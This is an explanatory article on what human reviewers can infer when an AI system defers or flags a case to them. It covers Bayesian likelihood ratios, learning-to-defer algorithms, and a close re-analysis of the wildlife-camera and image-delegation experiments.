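# What experts infer from the fact that an AI routed a case to them

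## What the arrival of a case can tell a reviewer

Many organisations let an AI system decide part of their caseload and pass the rest to people. Online platforms automatically filter out the plainly unacceptable posts and leave the others to moderators. A bank's model flags a card payment as probable fraud, and an analyst looks at it. The person who receives such a case, the reviewer, has to examine it and decide. A rule selected the case from a larger pool, and a reviewer who knows or guesses this has some information about the case before looking at it. How much information, and about what, depends on the rule.

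Routing is any automatic decision to send a case to a human reviewer. Deferral means routing a case because the AI is unsure, or because its designers expect it to do worse than the human on that case. Flagging means routing a case because the AI rates it as suspicious or high risk.

Both kinds of rule usually work from an AI score, such as the estimated probability that a case is positive (for example, that a payment is fraudulent or an X-ray shows a tumour). The AI prediction is the answer the AI would give, normally "positive" when the score exceeds some cut-off. A flagging rule sends a person the cases with high scores. A deferral rule typically sends those with scores in the middle, where the AI's prediction is uncertain. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a deferral rule for photographs from motion-triggered wildlife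 cameras, which sends an image to a person when its score falls between two thresholds. One can set the thresholds by trying every pair on a grid and keeping the pair that makes the AI and the human jointly most accurate, subject to a limit on how many images people have to look at. They chose a limit of 1%, so a memory card with 5,000 images leaves about 50 for a person.

Researchers classify such designs as selective prediction, in which the AI answers some cases and withholds its answer on the rest, or as learning to defer, in which they train a model to decide whether it or a human should answer each case.

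### Four messages

A case can arrive with or without an explanation. Bondi and colleagues distinguish two pieces of information that a system can display next to it. One is the AI prediction. The other is the deferral status, the message that the AI has passed this case to the human, without any hint of what the AI predicts. Combining them gives four possibilities, here with the wording from the wildlife study:

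- Nothing: the reviewer sees only the image.
- Deferral status only: "AI model deferred."
- Prediction only: "AI model predicts no animal present."
- Both: "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present."

A reviewer who knows that the AI flagged a case as suspicious also knows the AI's prediction. Deferral status, at least on its face, doesn't reveal what the AI predicted.

If staff know that only routed cases reach their queue, they can tell that the AI deferred on every case in it, even if the screen doesn't show this. Experimenters can withhold that knowledge. Bondi and colleagues, for instance, did not tell their participants that the AI had deferred on every image in the test.

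### Bayes' rule for a routed case

The prior is the probability that a reviewer gives to a conclusion before looking at the case itself. With no other information, a sensible prior is the prevalence, meaning the share of positives in the set that the case came from. Routing changes that set. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in odds (the chance that a case is positive divided by the chance that it is not):

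posterior odds = prior odds × P(routed | positive) / P(routed | negative)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the rule is to route a positive case than a negative one.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases are positive, so the prior is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that a suspicion rule routes 160 of the positives (80%) and 490 of the negatives (5%) to a reviewer. The likelihood ratio is then 16, and the posterior odds are 16 to 49. Counting the cases gives the same answer, since 160 of the 650 in the queue are positive, or about 25%.

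The flag raises the chance that a case is positive twelvefold, but three in four flagged cases are still negative. A reviewer who concludes "something is probably wrong with this one" is therefore overestimating the risk. The rule also lowers the rate of positives among the cases nobody reviews, to 40 in 9,350, or 0.4%. The 40 positive cases it missed are its false negatives, and the 490 negative cases it flagged are its false positives.

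Now suppose a different rule routes 15% of each class, 30 positives and 1,470 negatives. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance that a routed case is positive stays at 2%. The reviewer learns nothing from its arrival about whether it is positive, but may learn something about how hard it is. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cases are hard, in equal proportion among positives and negatives, and the 1,500 routed cases include 1,200 of the hard ones. The chance that a case is hard then rises from 20% to 80% when it arrives. Both calculations use Bayes' rule, the second with "hard" in place of "positive".

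### When "the AI is unsure" is strong evidence

For rare conditions, a deferral, like a flag, usually carries information about the answer to a case as well as its difficulty.

A score is calibrated if 30% of cases scored 0.3 turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. A deferral rule that routes calibrated scores between 0.3 and 0.7 therefore sends reviewers cases with a 30–70% chance of being positive, whatever the prevalence. A reviewer learns little from this if half of all cases are positive, but a great deal if only 2% are. Raising the probability from 2% (odds of 1 to 49) to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of 21, and raising it to 70% takes about 114. Even a score at the bottom of the "unsure" band is stronger evidence than a referral under the suspicion rule above, which has a likelihood ratio of 16.

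The score has to be calibrated for the population the system screens. Developers often train on sets with as many positives as negatives. If nobody corrects the scores, then at a true prevalence of 2% a score of 0.5 means a 2% chance that the case is positive, and scores from 0.3 to 0.7 correspond to chances from just under 1% to about 4.5%. A reviewer who sees only "the AI is unsure" cannot tell whether the scores were corrected.

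Real deferral rules do carry this sort of information. On the wildlife test set, the rule of Bondi and colleagues deferred 1,297 images, of which 603 (46%) contained animals, compared with roughly 30% of all the camera images. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which appeared in 3.21% of the training images. With the AI set to decide about 90% of cases itself, the three methods deferred 38%, 46% and 48% of the pneumothorax images. If the condition was as common in the test images as in the training images, a deferred X-ray had a 12–16% chance of showing it, roughly four to five times the overall rate. The likely reason is that a classifier's predictions are less certain for a class with few training examples, and a rule that routes on uncertainty defers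 those cases.

### Guessing how informative a message is

All of this supposes a reviewer who knows how often the rule routes positives and negatives. Mostly reviewers don't. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that a fraud alert or a "high risk" label has a bearing on the truth but comes without any likelihoods, so the recipient has to guess them. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the messages.)

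They ran an experiment on what people do instead. In each of 160 rounds, participants looked at a photograph of a face and stated the probability that the person was over 21. The screen then showed an AI assistant's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. About half received information on the AI's accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation for each age group; the others received none. The 377 participants, all US residents, produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after beliefs.

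Under Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio, people who are almost certain should barely change their beliefs. With the ratio of 16 from above, a belief of 50% rises to 94%, while a belief of 0.1% rises only to 1.6%. The participants instead changed their beliefs most when the recommendation contradicted something they were nearly sure of, and less when they started in the middle. They ignored it when it confirmed what they already leaned towards, and "Over 21" was estimated to stop having any effect at a prior of 62%. The pattern was the same in the group that had the AI's figures, so missing information alone doesn't explain it.

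This matters for routing because a reviewer of rare events starts with a probability estimate near zero, and a flag contradicts that estimate. These participants reacted most in that situation. However, they were online volunteers judging faces, and the assistant gave advice on every photograph, so they could infer nothing from the fact that they received advice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

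A reviewer who knows the routing rates exactly can still count the same evidence twice after opening the file. Suppose the suspicion rule flags every case with one feature, such as a particular shadow on an X-ray, which appears in 80% of positives and 5% of negatives. The reviewer knows that the AI flagged the case and raises the chance that it is positive from 2% to 25%. The reviewer then sees the shadow and, because it is 16 times more common in positives, multiplies the odds by 16 again. The odds become 256 to 49, a chance of 84%. The correct answer is still 25%, because the AI flagged the case for that shadow, and every flagged case has it, whether positive or negative.

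The full rule shows where the mistake sits. For evidence E found in the case itself:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(routed | positive) / P(routed | negative) × P(E | routed, positive) / P(E | routed, negative)

The last fraction compares positives and negatives within the queue. A reviewer who double counts uses the ratio for cases in general instead. A reviewer should still use the file. If the patient's history, which the AI never saw, is three times as likely in a positive as in a negative and is unrelated to the shadow, it counts in full and raises the probability from 25% to about 49%.

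*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats double counting as a case of correlation neglect, the habit of assuming that two sources are independent when they draw on the same evidence. Its example is a physician who does not realise that an AI recommendation already incorporates the key test results, and so counts them twice. In the model, the damage depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human knows. With little overlap, even a human who double counts gains from the AI's signal. With moderate overlap, a weak AI leaves the human worse off than no AI, and only a stronger one makes the human better off. With high overlap, the best choice is to let the human or the AI decide alone. These theorems describe a stylised decision-maker who sees an explicit AI signal, but a flag is also an explicit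 signal, though a coarse one.

Kovach and colleagues describe a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. In the model that best fit their beliefs, the radiologists double counted by neglecting the dependence between the AI's evidence and their own, but they also gave the AI's advice too little weight. These two errors can partly cancel, so a reviewer who double counts could end up either too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

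### Prior, effort and reliance

In the effects described so far, routing changes the reviewer's prior, so the reviewer needs more or less evidence from the case itself to reach a verdict. Raising the prior should produce fewer false negatives and more false positives, and lowering it should do the reverse. The shift can be mistaken. Someone who takes a deferral to mean that the AI looked and found nothing will lower the prior, even when the deferral rule's statistics call for raising it. The prior can also shift without any message, because a reviewer who works through a queue for long enough learns its prevalence from experience.

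Routing can also change how much effort reviewers make. A reviewer who believes a case is hard may look longer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that their participants did this, though they did not record timings that could confirm it. More effort ought to reduce both kinds of error, which would distinguish it from a shift in the prior. Effort could presumably also fall, for instance among reviewers who have cleared the last forty flags and expect to clear this one.

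The last way is through reliance on the AI, meaning how much weight the reviewer gives its prediction. A prediction shown beside a case can cause anchoring, where a value or answer seen before making one's own judgement pulls that judgement towards it. The reviewer's errors then start to match the AI's. Also telling the reviewer that the AI deferred the case should weaken this pull, because it gives them a reason to distrust the prediction.

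All three can affect the same case at once, and in opposite directions. Reporting only overall accuracy can hide a large change in behaviour, because a reviewer may make one more false negative for each false positive avoided, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

### The assumption inside learning to defer

The algorithms that decide which cases to send mostly leave out what the reviewer infers from receiving one. Early work on classifiers that may decline to answer assigned a fixed penalty to each refusal, regardless of who handled the case afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the error of the person downstream and called the result learning to defer. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if that person is equally good at every case. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and is poor at recognising the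 non-pigmented kind. The model should still answer in those cases if the doctor is even worse at them.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the version that later work builds on. Let x be the case, y its true label and m the human's answer. A classifier h produces the AI's prediction h(x), and a rejector r decides who answers, with r(x) = 0 for the AI and r(x) = 1 for the human. Training aims to minimise the expected number of errors by whoever answers:

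L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The best possible classifier picks the most probable label for each case. The best possible rejector, which the literature calls Bayes-optimal, compares two probabilities:

defer when P(m = y | x) ≥ max over labels k of P(y = k | x)

The AI defers a case when the human is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right, it defers to a human with a 75% chance but not to one with a 65% chance, however unsure the AI may be.

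The formula assumes that the human's answer, m, follows a distribution that depends on the case and its label, but not on r or any message. Madras and colleagues allow the human some side information that the model lacks, but they too describe the human's decision function as "a fixed, unknown black-box". Under this assumption, a radiologist is equally likely to read a given X-ray correctly whether it arrives in the ordinary pile or under the words "AI model deferred".

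If that is false, the rule can send the wrong cases. Suppose that on some type of case the AI scores 70%, while the human scores 75% when working alone but 68% after a deferral. An algorithm trained on the answers people gave when working alone will defer these cases for an expected gain of five points, but the system will lose two. A more awkward problem is that what an arrival signifies depends on the whole rule, so changing how the rule treats some cases can alter the human's answers on others. If engineers tighten the suspicion rule from earlier so that it routes 98 negatives instead of 490, the share of positives in the queue rises from 25% to 62%, and reviewers who notice will read the same X-ray differently. Comparing two probabilities one case at a time therefore no longer yields the best rule.

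Pesenti and colleagues state the assumption outright, as the premise that human performance is independent of the deferral policy, and Amin and colleagues observe that the field makes it. Two recent extensions loosen the assumption, but neither lets the expert react to the deferral itself. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) let the human's accuracy vary over time, because people tire. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system defers less when its record of the expert's performance suggests a slump. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) have the system choose what extra information to send with the case, and let the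 expert's answer depend on that information. An expert who receives none answers exactly as in the standard setup.

The evidence so far goes against the assumption that people behave this way. Bondi and colleagues found that participants judged deferred photographs more accurately when they knew of the deferral. But Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that hospital clinicians who read "the model defers to you" missed more of the treatments their patients needed.

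## Wildlife photographs passed to volunteers

The photographs that Bondi and colleagues used come from Snapshot Serengeti, a project that runs cameras on an African savanna and asks online volunteers to label the pictures. Heat and wind often set off the cameras, so most of the pictures show no animal. Someone has to remove the empty ones before species identification can start, and the experiment covered only this first step of deciding whether a picture contains an animal. This can be surprisingly hard because some animals are far away on the horizon, blend into the grass or are half out of the frame.

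The volunteers also supply the answers that the researchers treated as correct. Several volunteers label each picture until they reach a consensus, and a single volunteer matches that consensus about 97% of the time.

### The rule and the images it deferred

The AI is an ensemble, a set of models with one combined output, which scores how likely each image is to contain an animal. The rule defers to a volunteer when the score falls between two thresholds. Bondi and colleagues chose these thresholds using labels that volunteers had given in the past. For each candidate pair, they calculated how accurate the whole system would have been if it had used a volunteer's recorded answer for the deferred images and the AI's prediction for the rest. On the balanced set they used for this, a single human was 96.1% accurate and the AI alone was 97.2% accurate. A perfect rule for choosing between the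 two on each image would have reached 99.4%.

Deferring more images raised the expected accuracy but also the amount of human work, which is why the limit was 1%. The researchers estimate that a month's memory cards hold about 109,000 images, which would take people 302 hours to review. Reviewing only the deferred 1% takes about three hours.

On a test set of about 150,000 images, the AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of the 1,297 it deferred. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the rule finds the images on which the AI is close to guessing. The recorded labels can't show whether people do better on those images, because the volunteers who gave those labels did not know that an AI had passed them anything.

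### The experiment

The researchers recruited 198 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid each £7 for a task of 20 to 30 minutes. The participants first saw what camera-trap pictures look like, with a worked example. They then learned that an AI model would assist them and defer on some images, and they practised with it on ten images, nine of which it got right.

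Each participant then judged 80 images on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". The rule had deferred all 80, but the participants did not know this. They saw each of the three messages with 20 images and no message with the other 20.

The 80 images were balanced by outcome rather than drawn at random from the deferred ones. Bondi-Kelly, the study's first author, gives the breakdown in a set of slides, *Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*: the AI correctly predicted an animal in 20 images, correctly predicted no animal in 20, wrongly predicted an animal in 20, and missed an animal in 20. Half of the images therefore contained an animal, and the AI was right on half.

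Every participant saw all four messages, so differences between careful and careless people cancel out. But nobody saw the same image twice, so differences between images could still affect the comparison between messages. The researchers therefore drew four random allocations of images to messages and gave each one to about 50 participants.

### Accuracy under the four messages

Participants were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. They were right on 61.9% of images in that case, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Averaged across the conditions with and without the AI's prediction, accuracy was 60.4% when participants saw the deferral status and 57.4% when they did not. Seeing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The figures for "prediction only" and "both" in this table are calculated from those averages.

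| | No prediction shown | Prediction shown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral status | 58.4% | about 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Deferral status | 61.9% | about 59% | 60.4% |
| Average | 60.2% | 57.8% | |

All of these numbers are low. The AI had failed on these images, and the participants had only a few minutes' training. The status message raised accuracy from about 8 to about 12 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

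Bondi and colleagues also report that participants who saw the status message did far better than the AI alone, 61.9% against 50%. That comparison means little, because the 50% results from how they picked the images. The AI scores 57.7% on deferred images that aren't selected this way.

### Why wrong predictions pulled harder

The researchers used a conformity score to measure how far the prediction swayed people. For each image, the score was the share of participants who agreed with the AI when they saw its prediction, minus the share who agreed when they saw no message. The average was 0.08, so seeing the prediction led about eight more people in a hundred to agree with the AI. Conformity was 0.116 when people were unsure of their own judgement and 0.045 when they were confident.

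Pesenti and colleagues describe this as anchoring. It might equally be sensible use of advice, since people who are unsure have more reason to listen to someone else. The participants had also just seen the AI get nine out of ten practice images right, which was a good reason to give its predictions a lot of weight. But it was right on only half of the 80 test images, so its predictions there deserved no weight. The deferral status was the only hint of this, and participants didn't see it in the "prediction only" condition.

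Seeing the AI's prediction and nothing else raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI got right, but lowered it by 8.7 points on images the AI got wrong. Their accuracy on those images was 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

Bondi and colleagues write that participants incorporated wrong predictions more than right ones, but their figures don't show that people were especially susceptible to bad advice. A prediction can only change the answers of people who would otherwise have disagreed with it. With no message on the screen, 69.6% of answers agreed with the AI on images it got right and 44.9% on images it got wrong, which leaves about 30 and 55 dissenting answers in a hundred. Showing the prediction raised agreement by 5.1 and 8.7 percentage points respectively, so in both cases roughly one dissenting answer in six changed to match the AI's.

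People simply disagreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones, as any group that judges better than chance will. If they switch to the AI's answer in a fixed share of their disagreements, their accuracy moves towards the AI's. Here the AI was 50% accurate and they were at 58%, so their accuracy fell.

The same arithmetic shows how much the result depends on the AI's accuracy. If a is the share of images the AI gets right, then

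change in accuracy (in points) = a × 5.1 − (1 − a) × 8.7

When the AI is right on 50% of the images, as in the experiment, showing volunteers its prediction lowers their accuracy by 1.8 points. At 57.7%, the AI's real accuracy on deferred images, the loss would be only 0.7 points, and above about 63% the prediction would start to help. These estimates assume that people would react the same way to a different mix of images. They suggest that the harm found in the experiment is specific to an AI no more accurate than a coin flip, and an experiment with fact-checkers found the opposite effect.

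### Humans and the AI stumble on the same images

Bondi and colleagues attribute the harm partly to the fact that people and the AI tend to get the same images wrong. A distant gazelle, for example, is hard for both to detect. When they saw no prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images that the AI got right and on only 50.5% of those that it got wrong. Their ratings also rose with the AI's scores, though the correlation was weak (0.27).

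The overlap doesn't explain why predictions lowered accuracy. Without it, if people had been right on 58.4% of images whether the prediction was right or wrong, they would have disagreed with 41.6% of the right predictions and 58.4% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 17 points. With the overlap, the figures are about 34% and 51%, also a gap of about 17 points.

The overlap does limit the benefit of deferring to people in the first place. Deferring helps when the person can correct the AI's mistakes, but these participants performed at chance on the images the AI got wrong.

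### Both messages together

Adding the deferral status seems to have reduced the prediction's influence on the volunteers. On the images the AI got wrong, they performed at chance when they saw both messages, much as they did when they saw neither. Their accuracy dropped to 41.9% only when they saw the prediction alone. In the statistical analysis, the effect of a right or wrong prediction depended strongly on whether the deferral status accompanied it.

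Yet accuracy with both messages was about three points lower than with the status alone. If the wrong predictions no longer lowered accuracy, the loss must have come from the images the AI got right, where a prediction should help. Bondi and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps some participants took "deferred, but predicts" as a reason to choose the opposite answer, or the images under the two messages differed in difficulty.

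### Did people concentrate harder?

The researchers suggest that the status message helped because it made people concentrate harder. This remains a conjecture without timings, which they recommend that future studies record. It assumes that people infer that a case is difficult and that their extra effort makes them more accurate. A study of hospital clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues offers a little evidence for the first assumption. The clinicians rated the difficulty of each patient's case on a four-point scale, and the average was 1.17 when no AI was involved, 1.20 when they saw all of its predictions and 1.27 when it deferred on some of them. These differences are small and were not tested for significance. The study does not support the second assumption, because the clinicians' accuracy did not rise. However, their task involved several possible diagnoses per patient, and the AI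 withheld only some of its predictions. Jabbour and colleagues caution that results from yes-or-no tasks do not carry over directly to theirs.

The wildlife data are at least compatible with extra effort. Participants who saw only the deferral status were at chance on the images the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 61.9%, so they must have been right on about 73% of the images the AI got right, compared with about 66% for participants who saw no message. Looking longer would help most on images where there is something to make out. However, Bondi and colleagues report a combined accuracy of 66.3% for the two conditions on the images the AI got right, which is too low to fit these estimates, so this breakdown is shaky.

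Three other explanations are open.

Part of the 3.5-point difference may have arisen because people relaxed on the unmarked images rather than because they tried harder on the marked ones. Messages alternated within a session, so a participant might see "AI model deferred" on one photograph and nothing on the next, and might infer that the AI had no trouble with the second, although it had deferred on both. In a queue where every case carries the message, there would be no such contrast, and the benefit might shrink. A comparison group that never saw any message would have shown whether people relaxed.

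The message may also have changed what people expected to see. Someone who thinks an image probably contains an animal if the AI couldn't decide will answer "animal" more often, which could raise or lower accuracy. Separating this effect from extra effort would require the false negatives and false positives under each message, but the paper breaks down results by whether the AI was right rather than by whether an animal was present.

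The last possibility is luck in the allocation of images. If the four allocations were independent random draws, some messages will have ended up with easier photographs than others. The share of people who get an image right could plausibly vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points if some animals are obvious and others almost invisible. In that case, two messages, each with four draws of 20 images, would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone, slightly more than the observed 3.5.

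The reported significance (p < 0.001) doesn't rule this out. The test treats the 198 participants as the sample, so it shows that a new group of people would probably do better with the status message on the same images in the same allocations. It is much weaker evidence about a new set of images. The design may have been better controlled than described, since Bondi and colleagues also state that each image appeared both with no message and with the prediction only, which independent draws would not guarantee. The conformity result is more reliable either way, because it compares answers to the same image under two messages.

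### From the sample to a real queue

Half of the 80 images in the balanced sample contained an animal, close to the 46% among images the rule deferred in the test set. This similarity matters because Pesenti and colleagues found, with pictures of galaxies, that people's accuracy changes when one class dominates a queue.

The AI's accuracy in the sample is less realistic. If the images are reweighted so that the AI is right on 57.7% of them, participants with no message would score about 59.6%. Passing a deferred image to a participant without a message would therefore gain about two percentage points over letting the AI answer. Adding the words "AI model deferred" would gain another 3.5 points, if the effect is real and the same size in the reweighted images.

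Regular volunteers might do better than that, because the rule was tuned on labels from Snapshot Serengeti volunteers, while the participants were paid newcomers who had practiced on ten images. Two experts who work with the Serengeti data also took the survey. Both did better with the deferral status, although the combined effect of the messages was somewhat different for them than for the participants. Two people can't establish much, especially since each saw 20 images per message, so a single image changes a score by five percentage points, more than the whole effect among the 198 participants. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific result, that the status helps and the prediction hurts, to hold across other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

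The effect on the complete system is also tiny. The rule defers 1% of images, so a gain of 3.5 points on those adds

0.01 × 3.5 = 0.035 points

to accuracy over all images. On a memory card with 5,000 pictures, that is fewer than two additional correct answers. In the test set of about 150,000 images, it comes to around 45, while the AI makes some 3,300 mistakes on the images it keeps for itself. Lowering that number would do far more for the wildlife survey than any wording on the deferred images. The wording matters more as the deferral rate rises: a system that passed 20% of its cases to people would gain 0.7 points from the same improvement.

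## People who were and were not told that an AI had delegated to them

The wildlife participants judged only deferred images, so their results cannot separate the effect of case selection on accuracy from the effect of knowing about the selection. To separate these effects, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, gave some people images that an AI had passed on and others an ordinary mix, and told only some of the first group where their images came from. They call this routing "delegation", which means the same thing as deferral.

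### The task and the rule

Participants had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 16 classes such as airplane, bear and boat. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, and contained visual noise that made them hard for both people and AI. There were 1,200 photographs, 75 in each class, and 145 online workers had labelled them for an earlier study. The researchers set aside 240 of them as the test set.

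Their AI has two parts. A classifier identifies the object in an image and gives its confidence. A human-error model, trained on the workers' labels, estimates how likely a person is to get the image right. The AI delegates the image when that estimate is higher than the classifier's confidence. These two numbers estimate the probabilities that Mozannar and Sontag's rule compares. The human-error model was trained on one randomly chosen worker's answer per image, so it predicts what a typical worker would do and does not account for differences between the individuals who receive the images.

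The final sample was 196 people from Prolific, who earned $1.50 for about ten minutes' work. They practised on three images without any AI and then labelled 20 more in one of three groups:

- The informed group received images that the AI had delegated. The instructions explained that the AI would decide for each image whether to label it alone or pass it on, and the screen repeated this with each image. In between, participants saw five extra images with a notice that the AI had already labelled them.
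- The uninformed group received images from the same delegated pool, but the instructions said only that they would label each image, as in the practice round.
- The control group had the same instructions as the uninformed group but received random images from the whole test set.

Participants weren't told how accurate the AI was or why it passed an image on, and they didn't see its predictions for the images they labelled. What the informed group was told was therefore equivalent to the "deferral status only" message in the wildlife experiment. The researchers excluded 13 people who failed the attention check or could not say correctly whether an AI had passed images to them, so the informed group contains only people who had noticed the delegation.

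### Accuracy, self-efficacy and satisfaction

After the 20 images, participants rated their self-efficacy, meaning their belief that they can do the task, and their satisfaction with it.

| | Informed | Uninformed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Self-efficacy (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |

Both groups with delegated images did better than the control group on all three measures, and the differences between those two groups were far from significant.

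The AI would have scored 60% on the delegated images and 75.8% on the whole test set. When the informed participants handled the delegated images and the AI handled the rest, the combined accuracy was 80.0%. One can work out from these figures how much the AI delegated. If X is the delegated share, the team's gain over the AI is X times the human advantage on those images:

80.0 − 75.8 = X × (84.5 − 60), so X ≈ 0.17

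That is about 40 of the 240 test images. The AI must have been right on about 79% of the images it kept, while the control group's average implies that people would have been right on only about 64% of them. The rule had delegated a small set of images on which people are much better than the AI, and the AI is better than people on the rest.

### Suitable cases or changed behaviour

The informed group may have reached 84.5% because its members received images that suited them, or because knowing that the AI had chosen them changed how they behaved, for instance by making them try harder. Comparing them with the control group can't separate these two explanations, because the groups differed both in their images and in what they knew.

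The uninformed group differed from the control group only in the images it saw, and it was 16.6 percentage points more accurate. It differed from the informed group only in not being told about the delegation, and their accuracy differed by 0.8 points, or about 0.2 points after adjusting for age, attitudes to algorithms and other characteristics. So nearly all of the improvement came from the selection of images. Hemmer and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Their headline finding that delegation "improves human task performance" doesn't mean that anyone became better at recognising a given image.

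Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, had already found a large gain from selection alone. In their experiment, 146 people labelled 100 undistorted ImageNet photographs, with ten possible answers each, on the same screens as people who worked without an AI. The researchers later calculated what would have happened if an AI had passed on every image for which its own score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. The combined accuracy was 87%, compared with 77% for the AI and 72% for people. Participants can't have reacted to the delegation, because it was only calculated after they had finished.

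This AI passed images to people based only on its own score, with no model of what people find easy. Such a rule can apparently work if people and the AI fail on different images. In the wildlife photographs, they tended to fail on the same ones, and the gain from passing images to people was small.

Westphal, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Understanding AI Delegation* that delegation could offset the disadvantage of people with low visual processing ability. That fits the selection account, since people who struggle with the usual mix of images have the most to gain from getting ones they can make out. But the article has largely the same authors, the same number of participants and the same main findings, so it is probably a further analysis of the same experiment, not a replication.

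### Self-efficacy as a mechanism

Management research has found that employees tend to perform better and like their jobs more when a supervisor delegates work to them, and other research links self-efficacy to performance and satisfaction. Hemmer and colleagues drew on these findings to predict that delegation by an AI would raise people's self-efficacy, which would make them more accurate and more satisfied, though they knew of no study showing that delegation raises self-efficacy. Self-efficacy rose, but it rose just as much in the uninformed group, so a feeling of having been chosen can't explain the increase, because nobody in that group knew that anything had been delegated. People in both groups probably noticed that they could recognise most of the images.

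The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. Being in the informed group went with 0.75 points more self-efficacy, and each additional point of self-efficacy went with 0.62 more correct images out of 20. Multiplying these gives the part that passes through self-efficacy:

0.75 × 0.62 ≈ 0.47 images

The total effect was 3.44 images, so self-efficacy accounts for about a seventh of it, even if one accepts the analysis. Self-efficacy accounts for much more of the effect on satisfaction, 0.29 of 0.34 points.

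It's doubtful that self-efficacy raised accuracy and satisfaction. Participants rated their self-efficacy after labelling the images, so someone who had just recognised 17 animals and vehicles in a row had good reason to feel capable. Accuracy could have produced the confidence, and the analysis can't show which came first. The link with satisfaction is partly built into the questionnaire, because one of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied people were with their own performance. Before they began, participants also rated how well they handled visual tasks in general. That rating was strongly related to their self-efficacy but did not predict their accuracy.

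The existing data would allow a better test. Each control participant saw 20 images, and three or four of them should have been of the kind the AI delegates. If the confidence that comes from a manageable queue makes people more accurate, the uninformed group should have done better than the control group on those images. With around 65 people per group, the control group would have given about 220 answers to compare. Hemmer and colleagues don't report this comparison.

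### How large an effect of being told could go unnoticed

According to the paper, awareness of the delegation "neither boosts nor reduces" performance, but the data are too imprecise to establish this. If the 196 participants were split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of being told runs from about 3 points worse to about 5 points better. That range includes the 3.5-point gain that Bondi and colleagues found when they showed participants the deferral status.

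An experiment of this size has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.5 points. It would have needed about 180 people per group to reach the usual 80% chance. The researchers calculated a sample size in advance, but for the regression as a whole, not for this comparison. The wildlife experiment could detect smaller effects because each participant saw all four messages, so the two studies may not disagree.

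The importance of such an effect to a designer depends on its size relative to the human advantage on the delegated cases. People beat the AI by more than 20 points on Hemmer and colleagues' delegated images, so delegating them would still be right if the message raised or lowered their performance by a few points. In the wildlife study, people who saw no message beat the AI by only about two points, so a 3.5-point change from the wording is larger than the benefit of asking a person.

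### Why the message might have helped only with wildlife

If the difference between the studies is real, the tasks may explain it. People can see that a photograph full of visual noise is difficult without an AI telling them, but a savanna picture with a gazelle on the horizon looks like an easy picture of an empty savanna. People are poor at noticing this second kind of difficulty. Some of Fügener and colleagues' participants could hand any image to the AI, and among images that were harder than average, difficulty made no significant difference to how often they did so. They often believed that they knew the answer when they didn't, and being told that an image is hard is most useful in those cases.

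The studies also differ in the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, learning that the AI deferred can push people towards one answer, which may have contributed to the gain in the wildlife study. It can hardly do so with 16 equally common classes, but it could if one class were rare. With one of the three methods that Pesenti and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, for example, a deferral meant that a collapsed lung was considerably more likely.

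The message also appeared differently to the two groups. The wildlife participants saw it on only some images and may have relaxed on the others. The informed group labelled only delegated images, so they had no such contrast.

The five extra images probably weakened the message further. Participants saw the AI keep 5 of 25 images, or one in five, when in reality it kept about five in six. By Bayes' rule,

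P(hard | delegated) = P(hard) × P(delegated | hard) / P(delegated)

If an AI delegates 80% of all images, a delegated image is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to be hard as an average image, even if the AI delegates every hard one. At the true rate of 17%, it could be almost six times as likely. Informed participants who believed the display had little reason to think that a delegated image was especially likely to be hard.

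### Being the better judge and being the last resort

The selection rules also differ in what they imply about the person. Hemmer and colleagues' rule delegates an image when the person is more likely than the AI to be right, so an honest message would be "you will probably do better on this one than the AI". The image can still be hard for the person. The rule delegates an image on which the person has a 55% chance of being right and the AI 50%, but the AI keeps one on which the person has a 90% chance and the AI 95%.

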